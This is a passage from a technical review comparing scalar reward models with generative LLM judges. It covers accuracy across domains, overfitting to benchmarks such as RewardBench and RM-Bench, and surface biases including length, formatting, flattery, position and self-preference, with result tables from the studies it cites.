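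Two totals in the RewardBench column may be wrong. In the paper's detailed results, BTRM scores 96.7% on chat, 86.2% on difficult chat, 75.7% on safety and 89.8% on reasoning. Those scores average 87.1%, but the paper gives BTRM's total as 81.7%. PairRM's four scores average 81.7%, but its total is given as 87.1%. Either the two totals or the two rows of detailed scores are swapped. If the totals are swapped, BTRM's average over the four benchmarks becomes 70.0%, just above the judge's 69.9%, and PairRM's drops to 67.6%. If the rows are swapped, the averages in the table are right. CLoud's detailed scores also look wrong, since they are identical to those of LLM-as-a-Judge. The September 2025 version of the paper still contains these discrepancies.

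The judge may therefore not be more accurate than the scalar model overall. The claim of domain bias doesn't depend on whether it is, because the evidence for that claim comes mainly from RMB.

### Helpfulness and harmlessness in RMB

RMB tests helpfulness and harmlessness separately. Some items are pairs of responses, while others contain several responses, and the model gets those right only if it prefers the best response to every alternative.

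| Model | Helpfulness, pairs | Helpfulness, best of several | Harmlessness, pairs | Harmlessness, best of several |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-BTRM | 83.0 | 64.0 | 51.0 | 33.6 |
| DeepSeek-PairRM | 83.3 | 59.9 | 55.5 | 34.1 |
| CLoud | 81.1 | 64.7 | 66.1 | 41.7 |
| LLM-as-a-Judge | 78.5 | 55.8 | 73.9 | 50.8 |
| DeepSeek-GRM | 80.5 | 62.3 | 76.1 | 57.0 |

On helpfulness pairs, the scalar model is slightly more accurate than DeepSeek-GRM, at 83.0% to 80.5%. On harmlessness pairs, it scores 51.0%, close to chance, while DeepSeek-GRM scores 76.1%. BTRM and PairRM, which write no assessment, do worst on harmlessness, CLoud does better, and the judges do best. This ordering could mean that writing an assessment helps. It could also reflect the instruction data, because CLoud's critique-writing component learned from the same instruction examples as DeepSeek-GRM, and BTRM and PairRM did not.

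RMB's labels come from GPT-4, and human annotators agreed with only 75.4% of them on helpfulness and 78.0% on harmlessness. All five models match the helpfulness labels more often than the annotators did. One likely reason is that UltraFeedback, one of their training sets, also contains ratings from a GPT model. On harmlessness, the judge is close to the human figure, but the scalar model is 27 points below it, a gap too large to be explained by GPT-4's preferences.

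Results on RewardBench's safety questions support the same conclusion. DeepSeek-GRM scores 88.0%, while the scalar and pairwise models score 75.7% and 52.3%, though it is unclear which score belongs to which model.

### Narrow preference data

A scalar model learns whatever separates the chosen responses from the rejected ones in its training pairs. If the chosen response in most pairs is the one that does what the user asked, the model will give higher scores to responses that comply. This is correct for a request to summarize a report but wrong for a request to help steal a car. Because the model reads the prompt, it can learn that the preference reverses when a request is harmful, but it needs enough pairs in which the chosen response is a refusal. Liu and colleagues name five public sources of preference data, and none is devoted to safety.

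A generative judge can also draw on its earlier training, which already lets it describe what makes a request dangerous. It can write "refuses to assist with a crime" as a criterion even if few preference pairs trained it to do so.

If the data are the problem, a scalar model trained on enough safety pairs should do well on safety. In *Learning Latent Reasoning Traces for Scalar Reward Models End-to-End*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2026) trained a scalar model and a generative judge from the same 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on the same 43,201 examples. A tenth of the examples concerned safety, and the rest covered general chat, mathematics, science and code, and responses designed to mislead a reward model. To remove shortcuts, they had first discarded the 40% of examples that small networks could predict best from simple measurements of the text.

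In an in-distribution test, which used held-out examples from the same five sources, the scalar model ranked responses more accurately than the judge on all five. The measure was Kendall's τ, which is 1 when a model puts the responses in exactly the right order and −1 when it reverses them. On safety, the scalar model's τ was 0.929 and the judge's was 0.758, which means they put roughly 96% and 88% of pairs in the right order.

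The result changed on RM-Bench, which neither model had trained on. The scalar model averaged 75.7% and the judge 81.3%. Nearly all of the difference came from mathematics, where the scalar model scored 71.1% and the judge 90.9%. On safety, the scalar model was still ahead, 94.8% to 93.1%. So a scalar model can judge safety well, even on an unfamiliar benchmark, if about a tenth of its training data covers safety. BTRM's 51.0% therefore looks more like a gap in its training data than a limit of scalar models.

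Mathematics is harder to explain this way, because it made up more than a third of the training examples. The judge may have kept an ability it already had, since the same Qwen model, used as a judge before any reward training, scored 85.0% on RM-Bench's mathematics, well above the finished scalar model. The judge also did not always do better on new material, since the scalar model was slightly ahead on PPE Correctness. Lee and colleagues ran each experiment only once, so the smaller differences may be noise.

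### One score for unlike criteria

A preference label records which response won, but not whether it won for being correct, clear, safe or short. A scalar model has to infer the reasons from many such labels, and the qualities that decide which response wins differ from domain to domain.

One remedy is to tell the model more. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, a paper later published at the ICLR 2026 conference, gave a scalar model a second output layer that predicts separate ratings for qualities such as helpfulness, correctness and verbosity. Both layers read the same activation, and training minimizes the sum of two losses:

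loss = ln(1 + e^(r − c)) + (predicted ratings − actual ratings)²

Here c and r are the scores of the chosen and rejected responses. The first term is the Bradley–Terry loss, and the second is the sum of the squared errors over all the qualities. The two terms can use different examples. After training, a developer can ignore the second layer and use the single score as before, with no extra computation.

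With a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model and 40,000 preference pairs, the extra layer changed the single score's accuracy on RewardBench as follows:

| RewardBench subset | Ordinary scalar model | With attribute ratings in training |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 94.7 | 96.1 |
| Difficult chat | 37.5 | 44.1 |
| Safety | 66.2 | 81.1 |
| Reasoning | 58.4 | 62.7 |

Accuracy improved most in safety and barely changed in chat, where it was already high. Some of the improvement may come from the additional data, since the ratings came with about 20,000 human-rated responses. But a model trained only on the ratings averaged 55.8%, below the ordinary scalar model's 64.2%.

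Zhang and colleagues also offer a theorem to explain why the single score benefits. Under some conditions, including that the ratings tend to rise with the preference score, it shows that

average predicted rating ≥ k × (single score) − ε

for constants k and ε. A high single score therefore guarantees a certain average rating. The guarantee is weaker than it sounds. It concerns the model's own predicted ratings, which may be wrong, and it covers their average, so a response could still do badly on one quality. If ε is large, it rules out very little.

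Their main experiment tested generalization outside the training distribution by training the reward models on one collection of preference pairs and having the policy answer prompts from another. This time the attribute ratings covered only responses already in the pairs, so the joint model had extra labels but no extra text. The researchers used a 7-billion-parameter reward model trained on the second collection in place of human judgment. They trained a policy with PPO and, separately, picked the highest-scoring of up to 405 responses to each prompt.

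With 2-billion-parameter reward models, two existing defenses against reward hacking each failed one of the two tests. A method that scores length separately from quality did modestly well at picking responses, but the policy got worse under PPO, as measured by the stand-in. A method that keeps training the reward model on text generation failed at picking responses but improved the policy under PPO. The model with attribute ratings improved the policy's responses in both tests.

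With reward models built on Mistral 7B, neither the ordinary scalar model nor the one also trained to generate text showed clear reward hacking, although the attribute ratings still helped. A bigger network and more informative labels reduced the weakness on unfamiliar prompts, while the output remained a single number. The experiment didn't include a generative judge, so it can't show whether one would have done better. It also used a reward model in place of human judgment, and that model may share some of the others' mistakes.

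### Tuning to a known benchmark

RewardBench has been public since 2024, so developers can try many datasets and settings and keep the combination that scores best on it, even if they never train on its questions. This can lead to benchmark overfitting, in which the score rises without a matching improvement in the ability the benchmark is supposed to measure.

Liu and colleagues collected results for nine published models. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, a scalar model, had the highest RewardBench score (94.1%) but the lowest average over the four benchmarks (66.9%), which is suspicious. GPT-4o, acting as a judge, scored 86.7% on RewardBench and had the highest average (71.3%).

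In *PaTaRM*, Jian, Ruan and colleagues (2025) found the same pattern with RewardBench and RM-Bench. They also ran a more controlled comparison, training a scalar model and a pointwise generative judge from the same Qwen3 models on the same data. Their judge, PaTaRM, learns from labeled pairs much as the judge in *IRPM* does.

| Model | RewardBench | RM-Bench | RM-Bench, hard pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
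| Skywork-Llama-3.1-8B (scalar) | 92.5 | 70.1 | 46.6 |
| Skywork-Gemma-2-27B (scalar) | 93.8 | 67.3 | 54.9 |
| Qwen3-8B as an untrained judge | 78.1 | 71.0 | 62.8 |
| Scalar model from Qwen3-8B | 86.3 | 70.3 | 56.2 |
| PaTaRM from Qwen3-8B | 84.3 | 78.7 | 74.7 |
| Qwen3-14B as an untrained judge | 81.9 | 73.2 | 64.9 |
| Scalar model from Qwen3-14B | 89.9 | 70.9 | 56.2 |
| PaTaRM from Qwen3-14B | 87.2 | 80.3 | 73.0 |

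Jian and colleagues warn that RewardBench questions may have leaked into the Skywork models' training data, so we can't tell from the first two rows whether the differences come from leakage or specialization. The Qwen3 rows are more useful. At 8 billion parameters, the scalar model scored 8.2 points higher than the untrained judge on RewardBench and slightly lower on RM-Bench. PaTaRM, trained on the same data as the scalar model, scored higher than the untrained judge on both benchmarks.

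On RM-Bench's easy pairs, the scalar model beat the untrained judge, 84.6% to 79.5%. It lost 6.6 points on the hard pairs, in which the style favors the wrong response. Part of what looks like overfitting to RewardBench is therefore sensitivity to style, which can reduce accuracy in any domain. Jian and colleagues also blame the scalar models' need for large amounts of data, which is a separate claim about scaling.

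Each reward model then chose the best of eight responses. When the small model Qwen3-4B wrote the responses, the 8-billion-parameter scalar model's choices won 14.7% of comparisons on AlpacaEval, hardly better than the 14.2% for random choices. PaTaRM's choices won 20.0%. On IFEval, which checks whether a response obeys explicit instructions, the scalar model's choices satisfied 76.5% of prompts, compared with 66.5% for random choices and 78.6% for PaTaRM's. When GPT-4o-mini wrote the responses, the scalar model and PaTaRM did equally well on AlpacaEval. How much worse the scalar model did outside RewardBench thus depended on the task and on which model wrote the responses.

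### A test built from disagreements

A fixed benchmark can go stale, so Luo, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions*, built one from cases where reward models disagree. They rewrote prompts from six benchmarks and drew 1,000 of them, with five responses to each from a pool of 20 language models. Ten scalar reward models scored everything. For any two reward models A and B, the method looks for the two responses that maximize

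| (A's score gap between the responses) − (B's score gap between the responses) |

after rescaling each model's scores to run from 0 to 1. The ten largest disagreements for each of the 45 pairings make 450 test cases. Claude Sonnet 4 decided which response was better, and the Bradley–Terry model turned the resulting wins into a ranking.

Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, which looked overfitted in the DeepSeek and PaTaRM results, came first, agreeing with Claude on 91.6% of its cases. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, a newer model that ranks far higher on RewardBench 2, came last with 24.9%. The method picks out the cases where some other model disagrees with it most, so this figure doesn't measure its accuracy on ordinary comparisons.

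The ranking held up across five runs with different prompts and responses, and the majority vote of three researchers agreed with Claude on 94.5% of 200 pairs checked. The results still call for some caution, because rescaling lets a single extreme score squeeze a model's other scores together, which changes which of its disagreements look large. The test also seems to favor fuller answers. In one example, a user asks what happens if one lemming jumps off a cliff. Both responses explain that mass suicide by lemmings is a myth, but the Skywork model preferred the shorter one and Claude the more detailed one. Luo and colleagues count a preference for short answers as a fault in three of their five published examples. A model that has learned not to reward length could therefore score worse on this test but better on RM-Bench.

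Reward models overfit to benchmarks enough that a RewardBench score alone is not a sound basis for choosing one. But whether a particular model seems to overfit depends on which other test its RewardBench score is compared with. The older 27-billion-parameter Skywork model generalizes badly according to RM-Bench, but best of the ten models in Luo and colleagues' test. All ten were scalar, so that test doesn't show whether generative judges generalize better.

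### Judges can lose domains too

Generative judges' accuracy can also vary by domain. When trained with too small a KL penalty, DeepSeek-GRM collapsed on RewardBench's chat questions and RMB's harmlessness questions, where BTRM also failed. The finished judge's even accuracy is therefore partly due to a well-chosen KL penalty, as well as to written reasoning.

Su, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *RM-OPD*, describe a "seesaw effect" in judges that learn several domains at once. Their initial 7-billion-parameter reasoning model scored 71.9% as a judge on RewardBench's safety questions. Adding mathematics data and then code data to its training lowered the safety score to 68.0% but left its mathematics and code scores higher than at the start. Adding safety data raised the safety score to 82.2% and lowered the mathematics score by 1.3 points.

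The reason lies in the shared network. Each domain has its own loss and its own gradient, the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and a training step moves the parameters against a weighted sum of these gradients. To a first approximation, the step changes the loss for safety by

−η × (w_s |g_s|² + w_m g_s · g_m + w_c g_s · g_c)

where η is the step size, the w's are the weights of safety, mathematics and code, and the g's are their gradients. The first term in the brackets always helps safety. The other two help if the gradients point in similar directions and hurt if they point in opposing ones. Nothing in this depends on whether the model writes text, so a scalar model faces the same conflict.

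Rewarding a judge for its verdict also makes errors specific to one domain hard to correct, because the reward applies equally to every token of the critique and doesn't identify the step that was wrong. Su and colleagues therefore trained three specialist judges, one each for mathematics, code and safety, and used them to train a single student judge. The student writes its own critique, and each token is encouraged if the specialist for that domain assigns it a higher probability than the student does, and discouraged otherwise. The student's average score across eight benchmarks was 4.6% to 5.6% higher, in relative terms, than the averages of judges trained on mixed data.

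Training data from one domain can also improve accuracy in another. When Liu and colleagues removed the mathematics data from DeepSeek-GRM's training, its accuracy fell from 78.3% to 70.4% on difficult chat and from 88.0% to 85.3% on safety. In a smaller version of the judge, accuracy on safety fell from 84.7% to 76.9%. Su and colleagues saw the opposite effect, with mathematics data lowering their judge's accuracy on safety. Their judge started from a different model and was trained on different data, so how domains interact may depend on how the judge is trained.

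### Newer scalar models and RewardBench 2

The scalar models of 2024 and early 2025 may also understate what the design can do. *RMGAP* (2026), a benchmark of how well reward models generalize across different preferences, compared Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B with much larger language models acting as judges. Over four domains, the scalar model chose the better response in 69.97% of pairs, and the best judge, a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters, did so in 69.77%. The scalar model's rankings were also far more consistent, at 58.0% against 16.3%. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) likewise found that scalar models outperformed judges at 7 to 8 billion parameters on a set of benchmarks that included RewardBench 2. These averages show that newer scalar models can be competitive over a wide range of prompts, but not how much their performance varies within that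 range.

RewardBench 2 makes uneven accuracy easier to see by reporting results for six domains. According to its dataset page on Hugging Face, these are factuality (475 items), precise instruction following (160), mathematics (183), safety (450), focus, or staying on the user's question (495), and ties, where several answers are equally good (102). The labels come from programs for precise instruction following, majority voting for mathematics, and language models for factuality and safety. Differences in a model's scores across the domains therefore reflect differences in the labels as well as in the model's ability.

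Malik and colleagues mostly used new prompts written by people, which reduces the risk that a model has already seen the questions. *RewardEval*, a version of the same paper under another name, reports that models score about 20 points lower than on the original RewardBench. That drop is weak evidence of overfitting, because the new format is harder: a model must rate the right response above three wrong ones instead of one. If its errors were independent, a model that picks the right response in 90% of pairs would succeed 0.9³, or about 73%, of the time, a fall of 17 points without any overfitting.

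Training a scalar model to fix one weakness can also raise its accuracy in some domains and lower it in others. Luo and colleagues fine-tuned a scalar model on 4,500 pairs that reward models had disagreed about. On RewardBench 2, it gained 7.1 points on ties and 4.5 on mathematics but lost 5.4 on focus and 1.6 on safety. The six domain scores rose by 1.2 points on average, although the paper reports an overall gain of 3.1.

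In August 2026 a benchmark database at Stanford's AIMS lab listed RewardBench 2 results for 188 models and still marked the benchmark as not saturated, meaning that the top models had room to improve. Standings for individual models are less certain. Wizwand, an unofficial tracking site, listed the scalar model Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B-40M at 86.5% in June 2026, with a separate entry at 92.1% with no method named. It also gave the Skywork model 96% on RM-Bench and 79.8% on PPE Preference. The first Skywork model of that size scored 70.1% on RM-Bench in Jian and colleagues' results, so the scalar design did not limit models of that size to the earlier score. Yet a close relative of the newer model came last in Luo and colleagues' competition, and high scores on several public benchmarks don't guarantee good rewards on prompts that none of them cover.

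## Length, style and other surface biases

A reward model has a surface bias if it scores a response higher for its length, formatting, tone or position when these don't make the response better. Scalar models do badly on RM-Bench's hard pairs, in which the wrong response has the more appealing style. Generative judges have surface biases too, including some that a scalar model can't have because it scores each response alone.

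### How raters' habits become a bonus

The Bradley–Terry loss falls whenever the scores predict the raters' choices better, so training raises the score of any feature that tends to appear in chosen responses, even if it has nothing to do with quality. Suppose raters choose the longer answer in 60% of pairs whose answers are otherwise equally good, and the model adds a bonus b to the longer answer's score. It then predicts that the longer answer will win with probability P = 1 / (1 + e^−b), and its average loss on these pairs is

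loss = −0.6 ln P − 0.4 ln(1 − P)

The loss is lowest when P is 0.6, which gives

b = ln(0.6 / 0.4) ≈ 0.41

This bonus for length is correct as a prediction of raters' choices. It becomes a problem when a developer uses the scores to pick the best response or train a policy, because the longer of two equally good answers always scores higher, even though raters prefer it only 60% of the time.

Real preference data contain such habits. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, examined 2,500 pairs from the Skywork collection, which many open scalar models are trained on. When only one response was structured as a list, annotators chose it 65.5% of the time. When only one used jargon, they chose it 54.4% of the time. By the formula above, these rates would give bonuses of 0.64 and 0.18. The actual bonuses may be smaller, because the pairs weren't matched for quality.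 If responses with lists also tend to be more complete, a model that can detect completeness can attribute some of the preference to that instead of to the list.

### Lists, flattery, jargon and vagueness

Bharadwaj and colleagues made counterfactual pairs, two versions of one answer that differ mainly in one feature, to separate that feature from the qualities that usually come with it. A language model rewrote each answer to add the feature, then rewrote the result to remove it, so both versions had the marks of rewriting. They made pairs for five features (length, list structure, jargon, flattery and vagueness) and had three people judge each of 100 pairs per feature. They compared the majority's choices with those of four scalar models, all trained on Skywork data, and of three chat models acting as judges: Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

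The scalar models disagreed with the majority in 39.4% of pairs. Some disagreement is unavoidable, because even a model that had learned people's habits exactly would choose the longer of two equal answers every time. That can't explain why the scalar models disagreed with the majority more than half the time on jargon and vagueness. On average, adding one of the five features made people slightly less likely to choose a response (a correlation of −0.12) and reward models more likely to choose it (+0.36).

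In the list test, the scalar models and people both usually chose the list, and they differed on only 12.6% of pairs. The flattery test used questions that state an opinion, such as one about whether modern art is lazy compared with classical techniques. The scalar models chose the flattering answer about as often as people did, though often in different pairs. The judges chose it roughly 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people. The judges also differed widely from people on length and vagueness.

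#### Training on counterfactual pairs

Researchers can also use such pairs to remove a bias. Bharadwaj and colleagues started with training pairs in which neither response had the feature. They used GPT-4o to add it to the rejected response and kept the original label, so in the new pairs only the rejected response has the feature.

Adding pairs in which the longer answer loses can remove the bonus for length, but adding too many turns it into a penalty. In the earlier example, the longer answer wins 60 of 100 pairs of equally good answers. Adding 20 pairs in which it loses makes the count 60 wins to 60 losses, and the bonus becomes ln(60/60), or zero. Adding 50 instead makes the count 60 to 90, and the bonus becomes a penalty of 0.41.

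After this training, the scalar models' rate of disagreement with people fell by 22.8 percentage points on vagueness, 17.1 on jargon and 3.4 on length, but rose from 12.6% to 17.3% on lists and from 40.6% to 44.4% on flattery. The models had not been choosing lists or flattery more often than people did, so the extra pairs made them choose both too rarely. Their RewardBench scores hardly changed, which means RewardBench would not have revealed the improvement or the overcorrection.

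#### Separating length from quality

Other methods separate length from quality in the output layer, as Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) note in *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges*. In the simplest version, the model's score during training is

score = quality + b × length

and the developer drops the second term afterwards. The length term can absorb the raters' habit, which leaves the quality term free of it. The difficulty is that a thorough answer is usually longer than a partial one, so the length term may also absorb some of the credit for thoroughness. In the tests of attribute ratings described earlier, scoring length separately did not stop the policy from getting worse under PPO. Lee and colleagues' filtering of easily predicted examples avoids a separate term but gives up 40% of the data.

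### Values inherited from the base model

Reward models inherit some biases from the language models they are built on. To find these biases, *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) used ten scalar models to score every token in their vocabularies as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The vocabularies have about 128,000 tokens for models based on Meta's Llama 3 and 256,000 for those based on Google's Gemma 2.

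The models gave frequent tokens higher scores than they deserved, and their rankings depended on whether the prompt asked for the best or the worst thing. They also gave low scores to the names of some groups of people. One Gemma model scored "LOVE" at 4.56 and "blacks" at −9.25, close to "killers" at −9.31. Christian and colleagues suggest this is a side effect of training for harmlessness. If a group's name appears mostly in rejected, hateful responses, the loss lowers the name's score along with that of the hateful language. The word "pathologist" also scored −9.25, so not every low score has an obvious explanation.

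The ten models disagreed about what was greatest, and their answers varied with the base model. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, measured this with two lists of words from psychology. "Agency" words, such as "success" and "freedom", concern individual goals, and "communion" words, such as "love" and "family", concern relationships. Over 27 versions of the question that asked for the best thing, Llama-based reward models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based ones did, and communion words lower. An average of 2.3 of the ten highest-scoring tokens were agency words for the Llama models, compared with none for the Gemma models. Both differences in ranking reversed over another 27 versions that asked for the worst thing.

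The same difference is present in the language models before any reward training. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty multiplies the probability of each output by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward. One can therefore treat any two language models as the "before" and "after" of such training and work backwards to a reward, which is proportional to ln(q/p), plus a constant, where p and q are the probabilities the two models give a token. To keep very rare tokens from dominating, Christian and colleagues weighted this by the average probability:

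score = ½(p + q) × (ln q − ln p)

With Gemma 2 2B as "before" and Llama 3.2 3B as "after", "Freedom" scored highest of about 85,500 tokens. "Love" was second from the bottom, above only a formatting mark. "Freedom" also scored higher than "Love" in all 21 of the Gemma 2 and Llama 3 pairings compared.

They then trained scalar models from both base models with identical data and settings. With 77,000 Skywork pairs, the gap narrowed early in training, then stopped closing about a third of the way through. About 100,000 pairs from a different collection removed most of the gap, though some remained between Qwen-based models and the others. Two published models still showed a large gap after more than 630,000 pairs. They were trained with a term that preserves the base model's ability to write, which may have preserved its leanings as well.

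One-word answers are a narrow test, but a generative judge probably has these biases too, because it starts from the same kind of language model as a scalar reward model and usually changes less in training. The experiments measured the biases in the language models' word probabilities, but not in verdicts on full responses.

### Formatting and length in generative judges

A judge can be told to ignore formatting, which might seem to solve the problem. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, a study in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, tested nine ways of reducing bias in five judges. The style test used pairs with the same content, one in plain prose and the other in markdown, the simple markup that produces headings, bold type and bullet points. An unbiased judge should call a tie, so the measure is

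style bias = P(chooses markdown) − P(chooses plain prose)

A similar measure for length used 50 pairs of answers. In each pair, one answer was a version of the other padded to about 2.8 times the length without new facts.

| Judge | Style bias | Length bias | Agreement with people, plain prompt | Agreement with people, combined method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.76 | 0.40 | 66.0% | 65.5% |
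| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.72 | 0.24 | 63.5% | 71.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.68 | −0.12 | 58.0% | 69.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.40 | 0.44 | 65.0% | 69.5% |
| GPT-4o | 0.10 | −0.04 | 65.0% | 65.7% |

*The last two columns come from 400 comparisons in MT-Bench, a set of questions with human preferences.*

Markdown can make an answer easier to read, so a preference for it isn't necessarily a bias. To check this, Soumik had two people choose between the answers in 30 of the pairs. They chose markdown 57% of the time on average, compared with 73% to 97% for every judge except GPT-4o. Two people are too few to estimate the human rate precisely, but the gap is large for the judges at the top of that range.

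The direction of the length bias varied by judge. Claude Sonnet 4 slightly preferred the concise answer, while Llama and the two Gemini models preferred the padded one. When the shorter answer was a cut-off version of a complete one, all five judges chose the complete answer at least 88% of the time, so even the three that preferred padding could recognize completeness.

Asking for step-by-step reasoning lowered style bias from 0.76 to 0.60 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 0.68 to 0.49 for Claude. No method reduced length bias in every judge. A judge can evidently become more accurate overall without becoming less biased. The combined method in the table adds a scoring rubric to the reasoning and repeats the comparison with the responses in reverse order. Claude's agreement with people on MT-Bench was highest with this method, but its style bias was 0.73, slightly worse than with the plain prompt.

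GPT-4o's low style bias may not extend to other kinds of formatting. "Auditing the Judge", a November 2026 preprint from Microsoft and Yonsei University, rewrote answers to change one presentation feature at a time. GPT-4o changed its verdict in 39.4% of cases when an answer became a comprehensive list and in 36.6% when its length changed, according to EconoTimes' *GPT-4o Reversed Judgments in 39.4% of List Rewrites*. On average across the judges tested, lists reversed 28.6% of verdicts, a professional tone 15.4% and jargon 8.3%. Any rewrite can change a close verdict, so not all of these reversals are due to the feature. A statistical correction that needed no retraining undid about 31.8% of the shifts that the researchers attributed to bias.

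A second model can also inspect the judge's reasoning before the final verdict. Wang, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Models*, found that the best inspector depended on the bias. GPT-4o was best at catching appeals to authority and majority opinion, and GLM-5 at catching flattery. Kimi-K2.5 was the least affected by several biases when it judged alone, but it was poor at inspecting Qwen2.5-72B's biased reasoning.

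#### RightDiff

Rewarding a judge only for its verdict can reinforce its surface biases when the longer or better-formatted answer happens to be the right one. *RIGHTDIFF* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) presents a training method that also rewards the judge for finding the differences that matter between the answers.

The judge first lists the differences between two responses and labels each one material or immaterial. Factual errors, faulty reasoning and failures to follow instructions are material, while length and decorative formatting are immaterial unless the user asked for them. The judge then turns the material differences into a rubric, compares the responses on each criterion, and gives a verdict.

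A much larger Qwen model wrote the examples for training. It wrote each rubric without seeing the responses, working only from the list of differences, so that it couldn't invent criteria to suit a favorite. The researchers kept an example only if its verdict matched the known label and its quotations really appeared in the responses. The material differences and criteria in these examples became reference evidence for reinforcement learning, where the reward is

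reward = (1 if the verdict is right, otherwise 0) × (total match with the reference evidence / number of reference items)

Suppose there are four reference items, and the judge's claims match one fully and two by half. The total match is 2 out of 4, so a right verdict earns 0.5 and a wrong one earns nothing. Each claim can match only one item, and claims beyond the number of reference items don't count, so a vague claim or a long list gains nothing. Unlike the +1 and −1 rule used for many other judges, this reward still separates good judgments from bad ones when all the verdicts in a group are right.

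The 8-billion-parameter judge scored 86.1% on RewardBench and 76.1% on RM-Bench, an average of 81.1%. Chen and colleagues say this beats all open-source reward models, but their comparison leaves out some strong ones. Jian and colleagues report that PaTaRM, a judge built on a Qwen3 model of the same size, averaged 81.5% on the two benchmarks. The reference evidence also comes from a larger language model, so any surface feature that model wrongly treats as material will earn a reward.

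### Biases that come with being a judge

#### Position

A model that reads two responses together can favor one because of its position. When Soumik showed judges two identical responses, position bias was at most 0.04, far lower than earlier studies suggested. This figure measures whether a judge leans towards the first response overall. It doesn't show how often the order changes a verdict, because reversals in opposite directions cancel out.

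The usual remedy for position bias is to judge each pair twice, swapping the order, and call a tie if the verdicts disagree. On MT-Bench, this raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's agreement with people from 63.5% to 68.2% and helped the other four judges slightly. On LLMBar, whose pairs each have one clearly better response, it lowered accuracy for all five, and GPT-4o's fell from 73.4% to 62.3%. Much of this difference comes from the scoring, because people sometimes call ties on MT-Bench, while a tie on LLMBar always counts as a mistake. A developer who needs a reward can average the two verdicts instead, so that the two responses get similar rewards when the judge is uncertain.

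#### Self-preference

A judge may favor responses it wrote itself, but a strong model that picks its own answer may simply be right. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, therefore compared only responses of nearly equal quality. Twenty models answered 100 questions, and GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored every answer from 0 to 10. Two answers counted as equal if their average scores were within 0.25. Each of the 20 models then judged its own answers against equal ones, in both orders, and the measure was

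self-preference = (rate of choosing its own answer in both orders) − (rate of choosing a given answer by another model in both orders)

LongCat-Flash-Chat chose its own answer in 74.1% of pairs, against a baseline of 43.4%, giving it a self-preference score of 0.307. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored −0.229, meaning it tended to prefer other models' answers. Eight models favored their own answers, nine favored other models' answers, and three showed no significant preference. More capable models were not reliably fairer.

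Subtracting the baseline only partly removes general preferences for a style, although Yang and colleagues say it removes them. A judge that prefers markdown and writes in markdown will choose its own answers more often than the baseline even if it cannot recognize them. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) found that the style of the responses and the judge's post-training data both affect self-preference. For policy training, the cause matters less than the effect, since a policy from the same family as the judge could earn extra reward either way.

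The baseline rate can also be used to measure how consistent a judge is when the order of the answers changes. Doubling it gives the share of pairs in which the judge chose the same answer both times, because either answer in a pair could be the one counted. This share is about 84% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and about 1.4% for Llama 3.2 3B. Llama's score of nearly zero is therefore no sign of fairness, since it hardly ever kept its choice when the order changed.

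Yang and colleagues had the judge choose the better response separately for relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, then took the majority choice. This reduced self-preference by 31.5% on average.

#### Leniency in long lists of rules

Some judges check responses against written rules, and how they apply a rule depends on the other rules presented with it. In *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, Liao, Nadeem and colleagues (2026) gave six judges 500 conversations and 57 rules adapted from OpenAI's published specification for its models. The judges assessed each conversation against one rule at a time, and then against all the rules at once.

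In one conversation, a parent asks whether melatonin is safe for a 10-year-old, and the response recommends trying it for a few weeks. Claude Haiku 5.5 found that this broke a rule on regulated advice when given only that rule, but found no violations when given all 57 rules together. Depending on the judge, judgments on 65% to 79% of the rules showed a statistically significant change between the two conditions, nearly always towards leniency. One of these rules prohibits acting outside the agreed limits of a task.

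A second measure counts a judge as inconsistent if its verdict on the whole list differs from the strictest of its verdicts on single rules. Inconsistency rose from 10–30% of conversations with two rules to 40–80% with all 57. Part of that rise probably comes from accumulated false alarms. If a judge wrongly reports a violation 1% of the time, and these errors are independent, checking 57 rules separately will produce at least one false alarm in 1 − 0.99⁵⁷, or about 44%, of conversations. The comparison of single rules avoids this problem, but it doesn't show which verdict is right, since a rule such as "be concise" may reasonably give way to others.

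Requiring judges to report on every rule made three of them more consistent and two less consistent. Reinforcement learning worked better, cutting the inconsistency of Gemma 4 31B from 70.9% to 37.5%. Rewriting the rules to state which ones take priority also worked better. With the rewritten rules, the judge became consistent on about a fifth of the conversations and became inconsistent on another 4%.

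### Both families on the same test

Most of these studies used different prompts for scalar models and judges, or tested only one of the two. Zhou and colleagues' benchmark, JudgeBiasBench, tests 7 scalar models and 11 judges on the same altered response pairs. For most biases, a language model removed the misleading feature from the better response and added it to the worse one. For gender and race, the researchers put a statement such as "I am a woman" at the start of the better response. The benchmark measures the share of correct choices that became wrong after the change.

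| Model | Type | Length | Formatting | Flattery | Gender | Race | Average of nine biases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Judge | 11.2 | 22.1 | 8.1 | 10.3 | 12.7 | 8.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Judge | 22.5 | 17.6 | 9.2 | 8.9 | 13.7 | 12.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | Judge | 41.2 | 22.4 | 26.9 | 21.7 | 29.5 | 20.8 |
| Auto-J-13B | Judge | 73.8 | 61.9 | 50.3 | 18.1 | 23.8 | 46.7 |
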